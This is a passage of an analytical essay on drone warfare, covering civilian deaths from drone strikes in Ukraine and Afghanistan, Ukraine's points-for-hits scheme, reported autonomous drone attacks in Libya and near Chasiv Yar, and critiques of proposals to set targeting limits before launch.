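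The 89 to 11 split is not a reliable measure of how the two armies behave, because UN monitors work freely on one side of the front and hardly at all on the other. In September 2026 they verified 18 deaths in occupied territory from all weapons and said the real number was probably much higher, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). *Deadly drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, explains that the monitors geolocated more than 100 videos from Russian FPV drones in Kherson region but could review no Ukrainian footage from occupied territory because none was public.

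The evidence of a Russian campaign against civilians is much stronger than the evidence of a Ukrainian one. It is unknown how often Ukrainian pilots hit civilians, by mistake or on purpose. Ukraine's government could help answer that, since it says it has video of every successful strike.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

In two attacks in Afghanistan, American forces watched a target for hours and still misidentified it. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles carrying about 30 people through Uruzgan province, where American special forces were on the ground. The passengers were civilians, including women and children.

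When the men stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. The crew also thought they could see weapons. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children, but the crew were sceptical, and later reports used the word "adolescents" instead. The vehicles then turned away from the American troops, which looked to the watchers like an attempt to attack from another side.

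The commander on the ground relied on what the crew told him and approved a helicopter attack. It killed as many as 23 people. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed women.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's inquiry, blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew. He also blamed command posts that had failed to tell the ground commander that the vehicles might not be a threat. The army reprimanded four officers. By the inquiry's account, no one set out to kill civilians, but the crew had played down each piece of evidence that the passengers might be innocent.

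The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Warned of another attack, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They saw the driver collect a bag and load containers that they took for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers most likely held water. A drone fired a missile at the car in his family's courtyard, killing him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

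General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". Reporters then visited the house and Ahmadi's office, and the New York Times published evidence that he had been delivering water. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week later.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no breach of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He attributed the deaths to poor communication and to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

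More of the same video would probably not have saved Ahmadi, because the team could interpret everything he did that day as fitting the warning. Said recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the team's assumptions. That might have helped in Uruzgan too, although the analysts there had already raised the right objection and the crew had dismissed it. No software is known to have proposed either target, so people can make this kind of error without automation bias.

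### Surrender and strikes called off

Soldiers have surrendered to drones since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on Kuwait's Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone. They had learned that shelling from a battleship tended to follow its appearance. In late 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers who wanted to surrender to a drone.

Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier, surrendered to a Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut in May 2023. According to the Wall Street Journal, which later interviewed him, Ukrainian drones had been dropping explosives on his trench when he gestured to the camera that he wanted to live. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and it led him to Ukrainian lines while Russian forces fired at him. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots.

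Anitin's gesture worked because the person watching could recognise it and had an aircraft that could wait. An FPV drone carrying a fixed explosive has a few minutes of battery and usually cannot return, so a pilot who spares someone generally loses the drone.

Armies publish such cases partly to encourage more enemy soldiers to surrender. Both sides in Ukraine have also posted videos of drones killing wounded soldiers, and viewers often cannot tell whether the soldier could still fight. The evidence of cancelled strikes is also selective. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, Israel's military released footage of a strike that, it said, the crew had called off after seeing children. The footage is good evidence that crews can call off a strike, but no army appears to publish how often they do.

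Eric Schmidt gave a more general account. He told Gardels that FPV drones flown by trained operators had "produced minimal collateral damage in the engagements I've seen", and that artillery flattening a city block was far worse than "a $500 drone going through a single window". The comparison is reasonable, because a small charge that hits the right window will usually kill fewer bystanders than a barrage aimed at the whole street.

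But Schmidt makes drones for Ukraine and sees the war as a guest of the army that buys them. He limited the remark to trained operators and to what he had seen himself, and a crew with an important visitor is likely to choose its target with care. "Collateral damage" means harm to civilians in an attack on something else, so the term leaves out attacks on civilians themselves, which can be just as precise. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reports that on 8 July 2025, in the village of Dobra Nadiia, a Russian drone flew through the window of a woman's house and dropped an incendiary device. Another drone kept the neighbours from putting out the fire.

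### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine rewards its drone units for what they hit. The units upload video of each strike, and officials in Kyiv check it and award points. The units can then spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop run by Brave1. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Guardian that about 400 units were taking part by autumn 2025.

Destroying a tank earned 40 points when the shop opened. In October 2025 the government raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12. Wounding a soldier earned 8, and using a drone to help capture one earned 120.

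Supporters say the scheme sends equipment to the crews who use it best and gives commanders a reliable record of results. It also gives units a reason to take prisoners. A crew that cared only about points would try to capture a soldier whenever the chance of success was better than one in ten, even if it was certain it could kill him instead.

Critics object to awarding points for deaths, partly on practical grounds. Soldiers complained to the BBC that units tried to claim each other's hits or attacked vehicles that were already disabled. The difference between 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing him could also tempt a crew to attack a wounded man again, which is a crime if he can no longer fight. The published lists award no points for hitting a civilian, but they do not appear to deduct any either.

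The government changes the rewards to steer what crews attack, so it evidently believes that crews respond to them. Nobody has published a study of whether the scheme makes crews more or less careful about civilians. A crew that knows an official will watch the video of a strike may look harder at a doubtful car, or may simply not upload the video if it hits the wrong one.

### Orders, impunity and distance

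None of this shows whether distance made the Kherson pilots crueller. Answering that would require comparing how often they held fire with how often similar soldiers did when they met similar civilians at close range, and those figures do not exist. Russian soldiers did not need distance to kill civilians, since they shot many at close range in Bucha, near Kyiv, in March 2022.

Safety from return fire is not a convincing explanation either. Some drones that attacked the city of Nikopol came from the direction of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies. "They know that nobody will shoot" at the plant, a resident told the Commission. If safety were the main cause, attacks from there should be worse than attacks from exposed positions along the river. The Commission describes the same methods everywhere, but it did not compare rates, and its evidence could easily have missed a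 difference.

Orders probably matter more. In October 2026 a temporary local ceasefire took effect around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson. While it lasted, UN monitors documented no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region, only from mines. The river still lay between the crews and the city, and the crews presumably had the same drones. This suggests that they could stop when their commanders wanted them to. The evidence is limited because the truce was short and covered both armies, and the monitors say only that it may partly explain the month's lower casualties.

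The crews also had little reason to fear punishment. In May 2025 the Commission knew of no step by the Russian authorities to halt the attacks or the publication of the videos, which served as advertising for the pilots' units but could also be used to convict the pilots. The most active Telegram channel had over 50,000 followers and was registered with Russia's communications regulator.

A person in the loop is therefore a safeguard only if that person intends to obey the law and can see enough to do so. The pilots at Kherson could see their targets clearly, so a better camera or more time to look would have made them more dangerous. The American crews seem to have meant to attack fighters, and the threat of prosecution would have done little to help them identify what was in Ahmadi's car.

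## Letting the drone choose targets within limits set beforehand

The crews at Kherson and Kabul chose their own targets, but developers have begun to describe drones that find and attack people without anyone's approval. Some officials and scholars would accept such attacks if a commander set limits before launch.

### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported case comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel described how the Tripoli government's forces had driven back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar a year earlier, and how drones then "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

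The panel described how the weapons were programmed, but did not state that any attack took place without a link to an operator, or that such an attack killed anybody. Several publications nevertheless suggested that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. James Vincent of The Verge explains the difference in an analysis that Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints beside the original text. The panel wrote that remotely flown armed drones "or" autonomous weapons hunted the convoys, which leaves open which of them hit the vehicles. Artillery was also firing in the same battle.

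Turkey denied the account. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. A Turkish official quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* said the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both men had reason to deny it, and STM advertised machine learning that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." The evidence supports only the conclusion that a weapon probably capable of choosing human targets was on the battlefield.

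Weapons that choose their own targets are much older than the Kargu-2. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to circle an area for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar that switched on. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst Vincent interviewed, pointed out that a child in the street carries no powerful radar for a weapon like the Harpy to detect, but software that works from images might mistake the child for a soldier. He also said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it, so footage of an attack would not have shown whether someone was.

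### The test near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that, according to Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian unit had tested ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The test took place around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

The drones flew three to five kilometres to a set section of the front and began searching for targets, with no link to a pilot and no video. Glavnoe quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The unit then checked the area with ordinary drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

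Kokhanovskyy was not present, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The deaths were inferred from what was seen on a later flight, and on a busy front something else could have killed the soldiers. He also has an interest in people believing the story, because he wants Ukraine's rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need a person only at the last step. But he said the method was never used more widely, and someone inventing a test to sell drones would probably have claimed a better result.

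The result was poor if ten drones hit only three targets. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic told New Scientist that keeping humans in the loop must be more effective, but a single unconfirmed test of 2024 software is weak evidence for that conclusion.

The founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone told C.J. Chivers that its quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop, according to *Ukranian Drones*. If the link failed and the pilot could no longer abort, the drone could hunt alone. Chivers could not establish whether this was happening. X-Drone had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons by late 2025, but some were long-range drones that recognise an oil tank after a 500-kilometre flight, so the total is a poor guide to how many could hunt people.

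The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes another Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, as able to find and strike 47 categories of military equipment as well as infantry. These accounts make it likely that some drones in use could kill without human approval, but none proves that a drone has killed a particular person that way.

### Ukraine's rule and its practice

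Published descriptions of Ukraine's rule differ. One article in Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI "during the final stage of target interception". A literal reading would forbid terminal guidance, which the defence ministry tests openly and counts among its successes. Another article in the same journal describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Tom's Hardware adds that the ban concerns human targets. Only this narrower version fits what Ukraine does every day.

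Officials also disagree about future policy. Euromaidan Press reports that Danylo Tsvok, who works on military AI in Ukraine, said the country was not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human still made the final decision. But in April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, head of the president's office, argued for drones that can identify targets independently, according to Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, as noted earlier, wanted drones that would find and destroy targets without people. At the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke, other officials said that the government and defence companies were discussing looser rules.

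If the Chasiv Yar test happened, the unit broke the rule, had permission for an exception, or acted before the rule applied. The reported use of Hornets to search an area for military equipment is also hard to reconcile with Tsvok's assurance, though it may not break a ban that covers only human targets.

Sometimes the restriction is a software setting. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a developer said his company had left out automatic firing because it might hit Ukrainian troops. He added that "we can enable it" once soldiers have given more feedback on when it is safe. The risk of friendly fire gives an army a reason to keep a person in the loop even if it cares little about the law.

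### Does jamming require drones that choose?

The main argument for no longer requiring a pilot's approval is that a drone that needs it becomes useless when jamming cuts the link. Eric Schmidt expects every serious army to prefer a drone that can finish its mission alone. But that can mean either hitting a target that a pilot has already approved or finding and hitting one that nobody has seen.

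Terminal guidance covers the first case without removing human approval. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent, although sometimes the drone only needed to land within a "reasonable radius". Schmidt's argument is therefore strongest when the link fails before the pilot finds a target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 100 drones and 20 lose their links before the pilots find a target. If 15 per cent of the other 80 would succeed without guidance and 75 per cent with it, guidance raises the number of successful strikes from 12 to 60, a gain of 48. Letting the 20 disconnected drones choose targets without a pilot's approval would add 15 more, if they did so as well as the pilots.

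If jamming cut off 60 drones early, guidance would produce only 30 successes and autonomous selection could add 45. The case for removing approval is therefore much stronger deep behind the front, or wherever jamming starts well short of the target. That case also depends on the software finding targets as reliably as pilots do, and the Chasiv Yar result does not suggest that it does.

An army has other options when links fail. Fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot connected, as Michael Carey concedes in his essay for the Lieber Institute, though it is scarce, expensive and limited in range. A relay drone may also help. Schmidt leaves out these options by presenting a choice between a useless drone and one that acts alone, though they do not make autonomous selection pointless.

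Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, bases his argument more on speed. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he imagines a British or French warship with only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. This is a good argument for defending a ship automatically but a poor one for sending a drone to search for trucks, because the army decides when to launch the drone and can usually wait for another chance.

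### The asymmetry of restraint

Schmidt's second argument is about what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint." If one side requires approval for every shot and the other does not, people will think the permissive side has the advantage. The cautious side risks losing and seeing its soldiers die. Schmidt told Gardels that democracies have historically been unable to hold such a position for long.

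He called this a warning, and it describes the political pressure well, but the permissive side might not have the advantage. A drone that attacks without approval can hit friendly troops, waste its explosive on a wrecked truck, or kill civilians whose deaths reduce foreign support for the army. The permissive side gains only if the benefits of attacking without approval outweigh these harms, and nobody has published a comparison from combat.

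How much autonomy the other side allows its weapons is also unclear. Omand states that Russia and China have already fielded weapons with no human in the loop, but names none. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike autonomously, though the extent of human involvement is unclear. Russian commentators make similar accusations about Schmidt's drones. Each side can cite the other's supposed lack of restraint as a reason to abandon its own. Neither can easily disprove the accusation, because an autonomous attack can look exactly like a piloted one.

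Schmidt compared this with poison gas in the First World War. Everyone had agreed beforehand never to use it, he said, but once one side did, the pressure to match it became irresistible. Much of that is right. The European powers had accepted a ban on gas shells in the Hague Declaration of 1899, although the United States had not. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain used gas at Loos five months later.

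The rest of the story supports his argument less. At Loos, some of the gas blew back onto British troops. Both armies issued masks, and gas caused around 1 per cent of the war's military deaths. The British had matched a weapon that neither ended the stalemate nor gave either side a decisive advantage. States banned its use in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and in the Second World War the main powers in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield, even though they had large stocks and were fighting for survival.

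Armies refrained from using gas in large part because they feared retaliation, and retaliation requires knowing that the enemy has broken the rule. Soldiers notice a gas attack, but they may never learn whether anyone approved a drone strike. Restraint over autonomous drones could therefore be harder to restore than restraint over gas, which would make Schmidt's warning more serious than his comparison implies. But a weapon can also spread because armies overestimate it, and an army that tests the supposed advantage may find that it does not need the weapon.

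### In the loop, and removable from it

A British minister has already made the asymmetry argument. After a drone industry meeting in Riga in May 2026, Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that "there must be a human in the loop". He added that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one.

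Carey treats this as a contradiction. A more charitable reading is that it describes a normal practice with an exception. But then "must" is too strong, and the main question is who decides when the exception applies. In the published remarks, Carns did not say whether that would be a minister before a war, a general during it or a lieutenant whose drone has just lost its link.

Carns insisted that his view fitted existing policy, and he was probably right. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a looser standard than a human in the loop. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. EFE's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana* found it unclear whether his remarks marked an official change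 in policy.

Britain's new government has kept the wording. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, say it has also strengthened its commitment to military AI. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, again promised context-appropriate human involvement after Britain joined the UN consensus on preparing a new instrument, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Britain could stop requiring human approval for some attacks and still keep that promise if it counted decisions made before launch as involvement.

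### Moving the decision earlier

Under several proposals, human control would depend on those earlier decisions, as it now depends on approval. Carey thinks a commander should choose what a drone may do in each place and for how long. He argues that a person who approves machine-generated targets in a few seconds is only formally accepting the machine's selection, whereas a commander planning an operation has time to think.

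The first part of Carey's scheme is the program, which sets the types of target a drone may attack, the rules for attacking them and how far it may act alone. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air-defence system already choose between such programs instead of approving each interception. But a drone may fly over places that need different rules, and without a communications link nobody can change its program in flight.

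Carey therefore adds a map on which commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each and set the most autonomy that a drone may have there during a fixed period. Testers rate each type of drone for each program, and a drone may use a program in a cell only if its rating is high enough. The crew load all this before launch. The drone then changes its behaviour when its navigation system shows that it has crossed a boundary or its clock shows that the period has ended.

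Armies already use similar tools, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", areas where they permit attacks for a limited time, so Carey's scheme is less radical than it sounds. But it would let a drone with a high enough rating choose targets by itself even in a cell that contains a hospital.

Omand would have commanders assign weights to the factors a person already considers when deciding on a strike: how likely the target is to be military, how useful hitting it would be and how many civilians might die. He thinks a trained AI could use those weights to make the same trade-offs, and could log each trade-off for later inspection. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to follow the law in ground operations. He has since changed his mind because of advances in AI.

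Omand gives no formula, but a simple version shows what the weights could and could not do. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is military, *V* the value of destroying it, *H* the number of civilians who would die if it is not, and *w* the weight that the commander puts on each civilian life. The drone attacks if

*p* × *V* > *w* × (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose a truck is worth 10 points, a civilian van of the same shape would hold four people, and the commander sets *w* at 20. If the software estimates the probability *p* that the vehicle is a military truck at 95 per cent, the left side is 9.5 and the right side is 4, so the drone attacks. If the true probability in that village is only 50 per cent, the correct figures are 5 and 40, and the drone should not attack. The commander's weights are the same in both cases, and the error is in the software's estimate of *p*, which the commander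 did not set.

The formula would also let the drone attack a target that is probably civilian, which the law does not allow. If the target would be worth 1,000 points, a 10 per cent chance that it is military gives 100 on the left and 72 on the right, so the drone would attack a vehicle that is nine times as likely to be a family's van as a military vehicle. The law requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, however valuable the possible target. A lawful system would therefore need a fixed minimum for *p* that no military value could override.

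The Australian researcher Kate Devitt calls her version "meaningful human command". In a 2023 chapter with that title, she models her proposal on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before an operation, authorising what the weapon may do when events are too fast for a person to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive.

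The comparison with patients' advance directives explains how an earlier decision can still be somebody's own. It is weaker on consent, because patients make directives about their own bodies, while the people a drone may kill have agreed to nothing. When something unforeseen happens, doctors can also ask what the patient would have wanted, but a drone without a link to its operator has to apply the directive as written.

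### One flight over three places

Carey mentions a flight that passes over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy territory. Suppose a drone takes off at 6:00 and flies at 100 kilometres an hour. Its testers have certified it to attack armoured vehicles by itself, but not trucks or people. The village lies 4 to 6 kilometres along the route, the platoon is at 10 to 11, and the empty ground begins at 14. The table applies Carey's scheme with limits that a cautious commander might choose.

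| Place and time | Limit loaded before launch | While the link holds | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, about 6:02 to 6:04 | A pilot must approve every attack | Attacks only what the pilot approves | Attacks nothing and flies on |
| Friendly platoon, about 6:06 to 6:07 | No attacks | Attacks nothing | Attacks nothing |
| Empty ground, about 6:08 to 6:25 | May attack armoured vehicles by itself | Attacks by itself, while a pilot can intervene | Attacks by itself |
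| Empty ground after 6:25 | A pilot must approve every attack | Attacks only what the pilot approves | Attacks nothing |

Under Carey's scheme, the same drone has a human in the loop over the village, on the loop over the empty ground while the link holds, and out of the loop when the link fails. The scheme improves on the reported Chasiv Yar test. Both would send drones to a section of the front, but Carey's also requires a certified type of target, an expiry time and a record of who declared the ground empty.

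The table leaves some cases unresolved. For example, at 6:20 the drone may begin pursuing an armoured vehicle that then drives towards the village. If the boundary applies only to the drone's position, the drone could continue until it crossed the line, by which time the target might be among houses. The limit has to apply to the target's position as well, and the drone must break off early enough to miss the vehicle.

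The expiry time also means that if the link is down at 6:25, nobody can load a new period and the army may lose the drone. Commanders would therefore be tempted to allow two hours instead of 17 minutes, but the map would become less reliable the longer it stayed in force.

### When the map is wrong

Civilians can enter a cell after somebody has declared it empty. A person can walk about 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, and a car on a clear road can cover nearly 17. Keeping a cell empty for that long requires blocked roads or a very wide margin around it. Close to the front, where few civilians drive, a commander could reasonably rely on a cell staying empty. This is much less plausible 100 kilometres further back, where autonomous selection would otherwise be most useful.

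Friendly soldiers move too. A platoon that advances two kilometres may enter a cell where every armoured vehicle is a permitted target, perhaps with an armoured vehicle of its own. Headquarters could correct the drone's map over a working link, but if the link were jammed, the drone would keep using the old map until the period expired.

Navigation error makes small cells impractical. Suppose a drone without satellite signals drifts by up to 2 per cent of the distance flown, or 280 metres after 14 kilometres. To be sure of staying inside a cell, it has to keep 280 metres from every edge. In a cell one kilometre square, that leaves a usable square 440 metres on each side, less than a fifth of the area. In a cell six kilometres square, about four-fifths of the area remains usable. Carey expects the right program to change "block by block" for fast attack drones, but a drone with this much drift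 could not safely follow a map divided into blocks that small.

Carey answers that engineers can measure drift and refuse to certify a drone for cells where the drift would be too large. This works for ordinary drift, but an enemy can also send false satellite signals. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that the drones locked onto the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. If so, the software correctly recognised an oil facility but in the wrong country, and a map would have helped only if the drones could determine their position.

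Recognition can also fail in a correctly drawn cell. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that using such drones only where no one expects civilians almost entirely avoids the problem of telling civilians from fighters, but does not solve the problem of soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded. Software might detect that a man has dropped his rifle, but it may not recognise that a man is unconscious or too hurt to let go of his. Nasu writes that knowingly using a weapon that cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter (take no prisoners), which is a war crime.

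This is a strong reason to permit only unmistakably military objects as targets. The ICRC asked for such a limit, along with limits on time, area and scale, in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces. Carey's scheme allows this limit but does not require it, since a "defined target class" could be infantry. Limiting the drone to tanks and artillery would not protect a crewman who surrendered beside his tank, but it would at least prevent the drone from targeting him once he was away from the tank.

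### Who answers for a mistake

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon. The programmers could not foresee everything it would do, and they would be even less to blame if they had warned the army of its limits. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict it. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

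The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expected organisations to find someone to blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the person nearest to the system can absorb the blame, even if they barely controlled it, and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and public discussion focused on the mistakes of pilots who suddenly had to control a confusing aircraft.

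Sparrow and Elish can both be right, because a drone pilot may be blamed even if nobody deserves the blame. A pilot who gets 25 seconds to check each target already risks undeserved blame, and requiring human approval without giving the pilot more time could increase that risk. Carey's scheme would spare the pilot but might make a scapegoat of the junior officer who drew the cell instead.

Nasu rejects the idea of an accountability gap. He writes that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use and that states must ensure their forces obey the law. Carey agrees that nothing relieves a commander of responsibility, and Omand holds accountable "the commander who set the weights."

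This reply works well when the commander has made a bad decision. Even on Sparrow's view, an officer can be held responsible for declaring a village empty without checking, or for sending out a drone that he knows cannot recognise surrender. The reply works less well if everyone was careful and the drone still killed a farmer. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court would probably convict nobody. The same is often true when an ordinary shell kills a civilian, and few people say that artillery creates a gap in responsibility, but the artillery commander chose where to aim that shell.

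A state can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Victims would have to show whose drone it was and that the attack broke the law. Gerald Mako, who wrote Small Wars Journal's article on the Chasiv Yar claim, warns that a drone with no link to an operator may leave no operator log and no video, which makes a violation easier to deny. Omand's logged weights would show what the commander valued, but there would be no record of what the camera saw unless the video survived.

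Carey would record who drew each cell, what rating the drone had and when permission expired. These records would exist before launch, so they would survive the explosion. If the drone in the example destroyed a tractor on the "empty" ground, an investigator could ask the officer why he thought nobody farmed there, and ask the testers how often the software had mistaken tractors for armoured vehicles. Nobody can ask as much about the ten drones near Chasiv Yar, but such an investigation would depend on the army being willing to show its records to an outsider.
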